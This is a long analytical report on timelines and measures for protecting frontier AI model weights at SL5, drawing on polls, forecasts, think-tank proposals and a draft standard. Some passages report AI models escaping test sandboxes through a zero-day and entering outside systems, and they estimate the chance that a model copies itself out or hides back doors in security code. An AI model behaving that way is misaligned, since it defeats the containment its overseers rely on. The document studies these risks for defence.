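| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No AI company will voluntarily and successfully put SL5 in place for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for an entire frontier development effort would take less than six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

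The second statement combines several claims, so someone could agree with it because they think no company has the skills to build SL5 alone, or because they think a company could but would never pay for it. Dean took the answers as a consensus that labs will probably need government help. That fairly summarizes the majority view, but not all of the 63 percent think the task is too hard for a company.

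Only the third statement is about duration, and its goal is very demanding because it covers an entire frontier development effort, not just a single site. It also assumes more money than any published plan requires, and a start at any time in the following six years, when the tools might be better. Fifteen people still disagreed that six months would be enough. Their answers set only a lower limit, because someone who expected seven months and someone who expected ten years would both have disagreed. The result is equally consistent with Dean's 12 months and RAND's five years. The six people who agreed are in some ways more surprising, since they thought the work could be done in half a year with unlimited political will.

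With 27 answers, the true share behind the 63 percent could easily be anywhere between 44 and 78 percent, even if the participants had been a random sample of security professionals. But they had chosen to spend a Saturday at a workshop on AI security, so they probably worried about theft more than their colleagues did. The poll was also anonymous, so nobody can tell how many of them had ever built an isolated network or defended a system against a state.

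### How poll answers became 12 months

The second poll took place online on 23 January 2025 and had ten participants, of whom about nine answered if the stated response rate of 90 percent is right. They gave probabilities, and three of these went directly into the forecast:

- a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027
- a 32.8 percent chance that, if it found out that China had stolen a model able to solve every task in Cybench (a set of 40 hacking puzzles), it would urgently intervene to raise security to SL5 within six months
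- a 41.5 percent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's planned giant computing cluster, or one of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028

Dean based the 12 months on the second answer and showed no calculation. If the chance of finishing were the same every month, 32.8 percent after six months would grow to 50 percent after ten and a half months and about 55 percent after twelve, which is close to Dean's figure.

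But a building project doesn't have the same chance of finishing every month. The chance is almost zero at first and rises only once the slowest parts are in place. The question also combined whether the government would act with whether six months would be enough. An answer of 33 percent could mean that participants gave the government a 50 percent chance of acting and a determined effort about a 66 percent chance of reaching SL5 in six months, or that they assumed the government would act and gave the effort a 33 percent chance.

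The third answer is more useful outside the scenario because it doesn't assume theft or superhuman AI. The participants gave one large cluster a 41.5 percent chance of reaching SL5 in just under three years. Dean adjusted this upward, predicting that the leading US effort as a whole would be at SL5 at the end of 2027, because AI and the government both move faster in the scenario than the participants would have expected. The adjustment makes sense within the scenario. For a reader who doubts the scenario's pace, 41.5 percent is the better estimate, though even that is high compared with RAND's example of five years.

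The same group gave a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project had selected them to avoid this. For a Chinese project, the figure was about 32 percent. If the risks are independent, 51 percent corresponds to about one compromised person in 280. So even a lab with very good vetting has to defend against insiders, and its technical limits on copying weights have to hold when an authorised person is helping the thief.

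### Two months or two years

Dean added a probability and a time period to RAND's definition of SL5. In his version, a lab is at SL5 if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an OC5 attempt to steal its frontier weights in under two months.

A lab could meet this definition of SL5, with a 95 percent chance of holding out for two months, and still have almost even odds of losing its weights within two years. If the risk is constant and each two-month period is independent of the others, the chance of holding out for a year, or six periods, is 0.95 to the power of 6, or about 74 percent. Over two years it is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54 percent.

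The 54 percent figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 5 percent mostly reflects doubt about whether the defence works at all, a lab that survives the first two months probably has a good defence, and its chance of surviving two years stays well above 54 percent. If an attacker spends a year recruiting insiders and studying the network, most of the risk comes after the first two months, and the chance falls below 54 percent. RAND gives OC5 operations several years, so this second case deserves at least as much weight.

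The two-month limit also means that a lab can reach Dean's SL4 sooner than RAND's, which requires much more than a bandwidth limit. In April 2027 the scenario's frontier model has 10 terabytes of weights, so a thief would have to copy 5 terabytes a month to finish in time. That is about 15 megabits a second, less than many household connections carry. RAND's example for SL4, a yearly cap of 5 percent of the weights, would allow about 42 gigabytes a month for the same model, or 1/120 as much. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches SL4 largely through the quick fix of closing fast connections out of its data centres, after which a similar theft would take more than three months. A thief who went unnoticed for two years could still copy all the weights about seven times.

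His choice of two months is reasonable within the scenario, because models go out of date within months and a thief who takes half a year to steal one gets an old model. If AI progresses more slowly, the weights stay valuable for longer, so the lab has to protect them for longer.

A participant in an online forum about automated AI research used a much stricter standard. By "state-proof" security they meant that even a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights over two years, which they considered roughly the same as RAND's SL5. Under the constant-risk assumption, this requires a 98.2 to 99.1 percent chance of preventing theft in every two-month period, so the risk would have to be about three to six times smaller than Dean allows. Both call their goal SL5, but nobody has estimated how long it would take to get from the looser standard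 to the stricter one.

Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that no security is fully state-proof. This person thought RAND's measures would not give 80 percent protection for two years, and that nothing would except not creating the target. The first participant then clarified that "top priority" meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, not one of the Chinese state's three most important goals. The second participant agreed that this meant a somewhat weaker attacker, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file for two years while it is in use.

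The critic also objected that companies would refuse the isolation and the supply-chain rules. In the critic's experience, clients who heard what the assurance they wanted would require usually declined, bought something much weaker and treated it as equivalent. This is a reason to distrust any announcement that a lab has reached SL5 early, because a lab in a hurry can finish sooner by relaxing the definition. But it is one person's recollection and doesn't prove that SL5 is impossible.

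A reader who had commented on the scenario before publication found SL5 by December 2027 vaguely plausible, but thought the forecast overlooked an easier way to steal a model's abilities. Much of a modern model's ability may come from reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training, in which it practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. A thief might be able to compress what this stage added into a much smaller file, so the size of the full weights would offer less protection. The reader had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data, both for this reason and because labs were building smaller models than the scenario assumed.

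### AI labour for defence and attack

The forecast depends on AI doing much of the security work in 2027. Evidence from 2026 can only partly test this, because it comes from weaker AI. Dean measured an AI's hacking skill by the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a team of five top professionals would need. He expected this to be five hours at the end of 2026, 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours (about a century of working time) in December 2027. Most of the help from AI would therefore come in the last few months before SL5.

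So far AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than their repair. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a security company, counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in early November. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the two months since the company's previous check.

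The comparison makes the result look worse than it is. The large number counts candidates the model produced, most of which have not yet had an outside review, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger lists 5,087 as disclosed, so the fairer fix rate is about 4 percent. Even that was probably too low, because VulnCheck itself had found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates only occasionally. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches, or about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

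The ledger also leaves out much of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without an entry in the ledger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified through Glasswing by October. Nobody outside these companies knows how many flaws they have fixed.

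Even after these corrections, human review is still the bottleneck. Outside reviewers checked 1,368 candidates between 26 August and 2 November, about 20 a day. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, and the model was adding roughly 200 a day. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to the projects. VulnCheck reports that when this checking fell to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, they rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine.

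A lab repairing its own systems has an advantage over a volunteer who maintains an open-source project, because it can pay engineers and order them to drop other work. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to an EconoTimes article that doesn't mention how many remain or how much of the work AI did. A lab loses this advantage where it depends on other people's code, such as popular machine-learning platforms, because it has to wait for outside maintainers or replace their software.

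Formal verification could remove part of this bottleneck. It means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and a computer can check the proof. Writing such proofs used to take experts so long that few programs were worth the effort. AI models have become good at writing them in mathematics, where several recent results came with machine-checkable proofs. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, an essay from a cryptography blog, explains that such a proof is still only as good as the statement it proves, and that a human expert often has to check that the statement is the right one.

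For weight security, the first candidates for AI-written proofs would be small programs with a clear job, such as the one that limits how much data leaves the secure machines. It is fairly easy to write down a rule that no more than 100 bits a second may leave, but much harder to do the same for a guarantee that no attacker can learn the weights, since the proof would need a correct description of the chip, the people with access and everything an attacker could learn from the model's answers. The critic in the forum discussion similarly argued that even perfect enforcement of a security policy would not help if the policy had gaps. AI-written proofs could plausibly save a lab years of software work, but only for the parts it can describe exactly.

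AI labour has less effect on the physical side. It can help design a chip or a building, but manufacturing the chip, constructing the building and running background checks still take time. Dean did not divide his 12-month estimate into such tasks or allow separately for the lead times of new chips.

Attackers can use the same tools. Anthropic's *Security* news page describes a September 2026 report on operations in which malicious users tried to use its Claude models over the previous eight months. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July, in a harmless demonstration, by taking over two employee accounts. Hacktron used Claude tools to reach the company's internal code. That is far short of copying the weights, but it shows how a small team with a commercial model can get past defences that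 a lab relies on every day.

AI can also break out of a lab's own test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models used a zero-day vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a security test and entered a real organisation's systems. These environments relied on software to contain the models. An SL5 network has no cable to the outside, so on balance the incidents support RAND's demand for physical isolation.

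New attacks may add unplanned work for labs. On 3 December 2026, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported a joint statement by US agencies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both conventional and quantum computers. The details were still unclear. Confidential computing, software signing and remote logins all depend on cryptography, so a lab that has to replace it will need to redo parts of its defences before adding the next layer.

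Dean tentatively expected AI to favour defenders eventually, by 2028, because friendly AI agents would keep finding and repairing flaws. Until then, defenders have to repair thousands of flaws while attackers need only one. Judging by the Glasswing figures, this period appears to have begun already. Attackers have made little use of these particular flaws so far, as VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442.

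Relying on AI labour also creates a new insider threat. Dean gave OpenBrain's best model a 30 percent chance of being able to copy itself out of the data centre in December 2027, even with SL5 in place. One of his reasons was that AI might by then be writing most of the security code and could hide back doors in it. He gave the lab a 95 percent chance of keeping out a foreign state for two months, so by his estimates it is much less likely to contain its own model. To guard against back doors, a lab needs people or other trusted systems to check the AI's work, which would use up some of the time the AI saved.

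### The forecast for 2026 and the record so far

Dean predicted SL3 for December 2026, which is roughly where an independent essay from mid-2026 placed the frontier labs. He also picked a measure that at least one lab has since adopted. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and has cut the number of people with standing access to weights.

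He was less accurate about the reason. He expected labs to act because their lead over China had become more valuable, but Anthropic announced these changes after its own AI agents had got into live systems during tests. This difference matters for the later steps because an accident involving a lab's own agents can prompt stricter containment, but it gives the government less reason than a theft would to spend billions on defence against foreign spies.

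The match on SL3 is also weaker evidence than it looks. An outside rating of "roughly SL3" could be off by a level, and a correct forecast of this step is a poor guide to the harder 12 months that follow, which in the scenario begin with a theft and an emergency response in 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable AI progress had moved at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. In July 2026, they raised this to about 75 percent in a preliminary update. At 65 percent, they wrote, the rapid takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would end in mid-2029, or in mid-2030 after accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff. Dean's forecast places SL5 at the end of this takeoff, so SL5 would be delayed to about the same time. Stretching the scenario's timeline from April 2025 to match a 75 percent pace puts SL5 in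 late 2028.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the AI 2027 scenario saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. FutureSearch, a group of forecasters who studied the scenario's models before its release, expected superhuman AI programmers to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they found many of the scenario's specific predictions strikingly close to reality.

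Slower AI progress would delay both the AI labour that Dean counts on and the alarm that makes the government act. But the slow physical work doesn't depend on either. A lab that ordered its chips and started its secure buildings in 2026 would have two or three years to work on them before the emergency year began, and could then reach SL5 in 12 months more easily than OpenBrain does in the scenario.

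## The Institute for Progress proposals

Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, wanted the US government to start the slow work before a theft forced it to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, his 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, gives a timeline of two to three years, about half the five years RAND used as an example. The institute has also proposed giving AI companies faster permits for giant data centres in return for better security, and it discussed weight security again in an August 2026 report on automated AI research.

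### What the sprint would deliver

Nevo wrote that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would "still be years away" from being able to do so. He wanted the National Security Council and the White House science office to lead a joint effort by the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others, which he thought would have to coordinate their work over two to three years. (Copying the text from the PDF drops the hyphen and gives "23 years", but the web version has "2–3 years".) He showed no calculation for this figure and didn't write that any lab would be at SL5 by the end of that period.

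The goal is to create the option of using SL5. Government agencies could apply the finished tools to a model that a company hands over, or companies could use them directly, and the government could decide later whether to require this. Having the tools doesn't in itself slow AI research, as Nevo argued, but a lab would lose productivity once it switched to SL5, and switching would take time. If the SL5 Task Force's allowance of up to six months for the switch is about right, a lab could be running at SL5 up to three and a half years after the start of a sprint that went entirely to plan.

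Some of the work needs people and legal authority more than new technology. Nevo wanted the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and real employees' passwords. He also wanted the government to screen lab staff, which might require changes to employment law. US rules for nuclear power plants provide a precedent.

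The software work is much larger. Nevo noted that a leading lab's code can have billions of lines, and he wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop ways to rewrite the insecure parts and prove the new code correct. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, the Institute for Progress (2025) said that formal verification of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took five years. AI has since made such proofs much less work to write, but a lab's code is far larger than seL4.

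For hardware, Nevo set a target of at least level 5 on the 1-to-9 Technology Readiness scale. Level 5 means that a component works in a realistic test environment, while level 9 means that the complete system has been proven in use. He preferred a higher level, but the programme could meet its minimum target while labs still had no finished product to buy, so the sprint could end before labs reach SL5.

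### From a study to a full-scale site

The proposal divides the construction of secure data centres into three stages and gives no date for any of them.

The plan starts with a feasibility study by the defence and energy departments and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. They would find out whether existing sites could be converted, write detailed construction requirements and clarify who has the legal authority to build. The study should fit into the first year.

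The next step is small pilot sites that can run models but can't do pretraining, the first and usually largest part of training. Engineers would use them to test SL5 components and train staff. The sites could also run sensitive government work and, in an emergency, protect a model whose importance became clear only after a lab had trained it.

A pilot within two to three years looks plausible, because RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that an SL5 site for running models could be built with existing technology. Engineers would split the system into strictly separate parts and join them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. They would also formally verify the rules by which the parts communicate. The site's security also requires fixed software, few connections and very limited physical access. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends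 it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. The detailed design still has to be done, and RAND urges organisations to begin it and to start prototyping.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version, both modest sums by the industry's standards. It also quotes RAND's high confidence that such a site can protect weights over a "five-year operational period". This is how long the defence should hold once the site is running, and is unrelated to the five years in the 2024 report.

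Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow only after successful prototypes. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo expected them to cost tens of billions of dollars and to involve labs, chip makers, cloud providers and specialised builders. If the study took nine months and the pilot another eighteen, a three-year sprint would have nine months left for full-scale construction, and a two-year sprint would already be over. Agencies could save time by choosing a site and ordering power equipment during the pilot, but even then the full-scale sites would probably open after the sprint.

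### Why Nevo's two figures are compatible

RAND's five-year estimate covers the time until the critical measures are in use, whereas Nevo's sprint can end once the tools have been tested, even if no lab has deployed them.

The sprint also assumes far more effort. RAND doubted that anyone would begin the work without pressure. In the 2025 proposal, the White House directs the work and the government pays for much of it. The government would also share some of its technology for protecting hardware against tampering, which it has so far partly withheld because the technology is sensitive. A chip maker that could license a working method would not have to invent its own.

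The two numbers also differ in kind, because RAND offered five years as an example of how long the work might take, while Nevo was recommending the length of a government programme. Planners choose such a length partly for practical reasons. A sprint that began in 2025 would end in 2027 or 2028, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Nevo didn't give this as a reason, but it would be a sensible one in a proposal addressed to that administration.

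If he had meant that full-scale SL5 data centres would be open within three years, his estimate would conflict with the 2024 report, because he would have promised more in less time. The order of his stages makes this unlikely. So does the March 2025 submission, in which the Institute for Progress called an SL4 data centre "likely achievable within the next few years", said that no AI training data centre had yet reached SL4, and asked the Department of Defense to build a pilot. An organisation that expected one SL4 site to take a few years could hardly have expected whole labs to run at SL5 in two or three.

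The sentence about SL4 is useful because RAND gave no figure for SL4 and Dean's mid-2027 date is part of a scenario. But it is vague, depends on "targeted investments", and covers a single data centre, not a whole lab.

The drop from five years to two or three therefore suggests, at most, that the person who led the work on the SL5 benchmark thought a major government effort could produce most of the missing tools in the shorter time. It isn't evidence that labs got closer to SL5 between 2024 and 2025.

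### Special Compute Zones

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed that the government set up Special Compute Zones, regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Such a cluster would use as much electricity as several large nuclear reactors produce and would be about 50 times larger than the biggest AI clusters of the time. The government would speed up permits, help finance power plants and prioritize orders for scarce equipment. In return, the companies would have to invest in security.

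The proposal does not mention any of RAND's levels. It calls for enough security to defend against "the most sophisticated attackers", which sounds like SL5, but its specific requirements are much weaker. They are existing government standards, such as the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors and the "High" baseline for cloud services, both of which protect sensitive but unclassified data. The proposal states that these standards are incomplete for this purpose and calls for government experts to help with the rest, including site design, staff screening and test attacks. A company could therefore meet every listed standard and still be far from SL5, which requires an isolated network and eight independent layers of security.

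In *Compute in America*, a talk about the proposal, Datta (2025) gave three to five years for "secure five-gigawatt clusters", or 2028 to 2030. He didn't explain how he arrived at these years, and most of the talk is about power and permits. He gave no separate deadline for security, which would have to be ready when the clusters were.

At this size, construction does determine the timeline, and the electricity supply takes longest. A gas power plant can take as little as three years to build, but the Institute for Progress reported that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. Transformers take one to two years to arrive, according to rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal. New transmission lines take ten years on average. Datta blamed lawsuits for much of the delay, because agencies spend years preparing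 their decisions to withstand them. His example was the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which entered the approval process in 2014, had its first approvals by 2020 and was finished only in 2024.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a 5-gigawatt cluster would lose more than $25 billion. A company that could open a year sooner would therefore have good reason to accept costly security rules in exchange, as long as complying with them didn't delay it by just as much.

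A small pilot needs no new power plant, so its schedule depends on design, testing and clearances. The electricity queue is a reason to expect full-scale SL5 training sites to open late, but it has little bearing on when the first secure site could open.

For large sites, the long wait for power could even help, because security engineers could use those years to finish their specifications before construction begins. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later. Data centres replace their chips about every four years anyway, so chips are easier to change than walls and cabling. If the requirements come after construction has begun, the owner may have to wait until the next site to meet them.

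### The 2026 report on automated AI research

Fist and colleagues published their report on 6 August 2026. In one of its 23 recommendations, they propose that CAISI and the National Security Agency write guidelines for reaching SL4 or SL5 weight security, and that the government build a prototype cluster at one of these levels. They set no deadline for either. They refer readers to Nevo's sprint for the later expansion to larger sites, so the Institute for Progress has not replaced his estimate of two to three years with a newer one.

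According to the report, well-resourced state groups can currently steal model weights, AI companies can't prevent it, and no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5.

Fist and colleagues give several dates for the automation of AI research, which would make the weights most worth stealing. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. A simple forecast by the research organisation METR is later, with more than 99 percent of AI research tasks automated by 2032. Fist and colleagues expect foreign governments to give high priority to stealing a model that can do all of this work, since they could use it to speed up their own training.

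A sprint that began when the report came out would end between August 2028 and August 2029, five to seventeen months after OpenAI's target. If it had begun in mid-2025, it would have ended between nine months before the target and a few months after.

The prototype cluster is partly a fallback for this situation, because a lab could move a dangerous or valuable model there at short notice. The move would come too late if someone had already stolen a copy. The recommended pilot is also designed for running models, while automated AI research involves training new ones. A lab could keep its automated researcher safe there, but would struggle to do frontier research with fixed software and hardly any connections.

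Fist and colleagues want the secure cluster kept apart from another of their projects, a data centre whose owner can prove to outsiders what its chips are doing, because the equipment needed for those proofs could give attackers more ways in. If the government later wanted both properties at one site, engineers would first have to resolve this conflict, and none of the think tank's dates includes time for that work.

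### What the US government has adopted

The government has adopted several parts of these proposals but has moved faster on permits than on security. President Biden's January 2025 order opened federal land to AI data centres and attached some security requirements, which the Institute for Progress considered too weak. The Department of Energy then asked companies about leasing its land, and Fist (2025) told a congressional committee that this was creating what his organisation called Special Compute Zones. According to New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Trump administration revoked the order six months after Biden signed it.

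The Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025) explains that the order that followed in July 2025 is mainly about permits and resources for large projects, including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. The security goals are in the AI Action Plan of the same month, which recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon was to lead this work. The plan also calls for military and intelligence data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. That goal is very close to RAND's description of SL5, but it applies to the government's own computing, so a company that gets a faster permit doesn't have to meet it.

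A national security memorandum of June 2026 came closer to Nevo's sprint. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum told the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies on preventing the theft of advanced models. White House officials had 90 days, until September, to draw up a plan for government computing that includes commissioning high-security AI facilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Agencies had 120 days, until October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies for joint test attacks, staff vetting, shared research and better protection of data centres. These measures cover many of the items on Nevo's list, but the deadlines were for a plan and for partnerships, and labs can decline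 to take part.

Technical standards are at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft guideline on the security of AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a general model of such a site and a study of threats and security gaps. The agenda for a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force about SL5 as a new "overlay", a set of additions to an existing catalogue of security measures. The next speaker, from RAND, presented a standard for SL3.

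## Engineering plans that work back from 2028 or 2029

The SL5 overlay on the NIST workshop's agenda is part of an engineering plan. Its planners began by choosing a date by which labs should be able to use SL5, rather than by estimating how many years it will take. They then listed what has to exist by that date and looked for the items that take longest to get. For example, if a lab wants a secure site in July 2028 and suitable chips take three years to design and produce, it has to settle the design with the chip maker by July 2025, even if everything else could be ready in six months.

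Lead times are good evidence against dates that are too early. If a lab's slowest item takes four years, the lab won't finish in three, whatever it spends. Lead times are much weaker evidence that a lab will finish on time, because items the planners forgot and late deliveries delay the finish.

### What Thiergart thought achievable and what she thought necessary

The plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. In her May 2025 talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Thiergart said its mission was to give US labs the option to deploy SL5 within three years (by May 2028), ideally sooner. She also said that the infrastructure work "needs to happen in one to two years" (between May 2026 and May 2027).

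She had set out to reach SL5 in three years with a group of about 40 people. But she thought labs would need it in one to two years, because AI with human-level abilities might be less than two years away and superintelligence could follow soon after. SL5 requires a radically simpler set of hardware and software for training, and she listed how to get there in one to two years as an open problem.

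Thiergart also said the effort was "probably about three years late", though she thought it could still succeed if people tried really hard. This was a passing remark at the end of a talk, and she may only have meant that labs should already have had the option by 2025. Taken literally, the remark means that work should have begun in spring 2022. A programme that started then and finished when she thought labs would need it would have taken four to five years, close to RAND's example of five.

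The deadline also changed what she planned to build. She said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States or to staff the labs entirely with US citizens, and she considered government clearance procedures too slow for the industry. She also doubted that the best engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Other safeguards would have to compensate. Planners can meet a fixed date by replacing the slowest items with quicker alternatives, so an SL5 site finished in 2028 might be less secure than one finished in 2032.

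Her own impression of the labs' starting level was that most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and some seemed to be much lower. She said some researchers still had weights on their own machines, even laptops.

The labs' security does not seem to have improved much since then. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. If those two people and Thiergart are right, two of the leading labs moved up less than one level in the first half of her three years. The comparison is rough because neither rating comes with a published assessment.

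### How firm the target is

Thiergart and colleagues extended the target to 2028 or 2029 in the March 2026 draft standard, so the latest target date is 19 months after the one in the talk.

The six months they allow for switching SL5 on also varies by source. The Institute for Security and Technology, which housed the Task Force, gives three to six months on the project's page, while its staff biography *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three. The goal varies too. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the Task Force wants to raise the probability that labs are protected against state attacks by 2028, which is more than having the option. Depending on which of the Task Force's published figures are used, a lab could be running at SL5 in February 2028, if it got the option that January and needed one month, or in June 2030, if it got the option in December 2029 and needed six.

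A lab can leave work that takes less than six months until after it has made the decision, but it must finish anything slower beforehand. The draft therefore covers only this slower work, in 43 controls (individual security requirements) that add to NIST's general catalogue. A full standard would also include most of the measures in existing US government baselines for sensitive systems.

Thiergart and colleagues write that such work takes "years", but they give no figure for any single item, so they can't have calculated 2028 or 2029 from lead times. The date fits their expectation of when labs will automate AI research, for which they cite OpenAI's goal of having automated researchers by 2028. They use lead times only to conclude that labs have to start now.

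### Chips

An AI chip normally receives instructions from a general-purpose server, the host, which can read the chip's memory, so a hacker who takes over the host can copy the weights. The draft standard requires the chip to protect the weights even from its host. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip first blocks the host from the part of its memory that it will use, then decrypts the weights and calculates with them. It encrypts the results before letting the host access that memory again. Because a large model runs on many chips, the chips also encrypt everything they send one another.

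The sender of the weights needs to know that the receiver is such a chip, so the manufacturer builds a secret key into each one. When the chip starts up, it records which built-in software it has loaded and signs the record with a key the host cannot read. The sender checks the signature before releasing anything.

A lab can't add these features to chips it already owns. The memory lock and the key store are circuits, and the circuits are final at tapeout, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. Security software on the host can't replace them, because the attacker may control the host. The lab therefore has to agree on the features with the chip maker while the architecture is still being planned, and later test a sample of the finished chips before accepting them.

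If this takes three years, a lab would have had to reach an agreement by January 2025 to install the chips in January 2028. That deadline fell two months before the Task Force existed. The lab would have until December 2026 if it planned to install them in December 2029. Meeting the early end of the target range therefore depends on features that chip makers had already planned for their own reasons, or on a much faster design process.

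A lab can address one part of the problem without waiting for the supplier. Even if a chip runs only approved operations, an attacker who controls the host might run them in an order that gradually copies out the weights. The chip's built-in software could enforce an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, the lab itself could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. This would make its software more complicated, and the lab would still need the memory lock.

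### Buildings and the size of a training site

Everyone and everything with access to the isolated network must be inside what Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. They adapted the requirements from US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold classified material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that blocks sound and radio signals. The shell has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and the openings for cables, cooling and fire suppression must not break the seal. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. The power supply needs its own filtering, because changes in electricity use can reveal what a computer is doing.

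The racks of machines that hold the weights get a second shield, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shield is meant to stop spies from picking up the chips' electromagnetic emissions and to stop an AI model from using those emissions to send messages.

To shield an existing data centre this way, a lab would probably have to empty the halls and rebuild them around every pipe and cable. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to plan as much of the shielding as they can before construction. The rules also apply to offices, so if researchers stay in San Francisco, as Thiergart thought they would insist on doing, the lab must build a Red Zone there too.

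Builders don't yet have a settled specification. The draft leaves open how much the racks must block and whether the machines with the weights need their own rack, room or building. Which of the intelligence agencies' rules apply depends on whether the lab wants to protect only its weights or also its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some measures for protecting know-how might need years of preparation. Older standards are of limited help, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used ones were not written for AI training.

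The limit on outgoing data may affect construction even more. The machines that hold the weights form a Weight Enclave, a closed-off part of the network that has to fit inside one facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave it. Two enclaves are not allowed to share a network link, so any data above the limit moves between them on encrypted storage media.

This would rule out the usual way of training one model across several sites, with chips exchanging updates throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day by courier. If that doesn't work, the lab needs a single site with enough power for the whole training run. It has to know this when it chooses the land and applies for a grid connection, and a very large site is likely to open later than several small ones.

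Research outside the enclave is easier to arrange. AI models can write and run experiments on confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network, where code doesn't need the full human review. To stay under the cap on outgoing data, the lab can strip out a model's intermediate reasoning and send only its answers, or send a plan for less capable models to carry out. The cap protects the weights only while they are far larger than everything the lab needs to send out.

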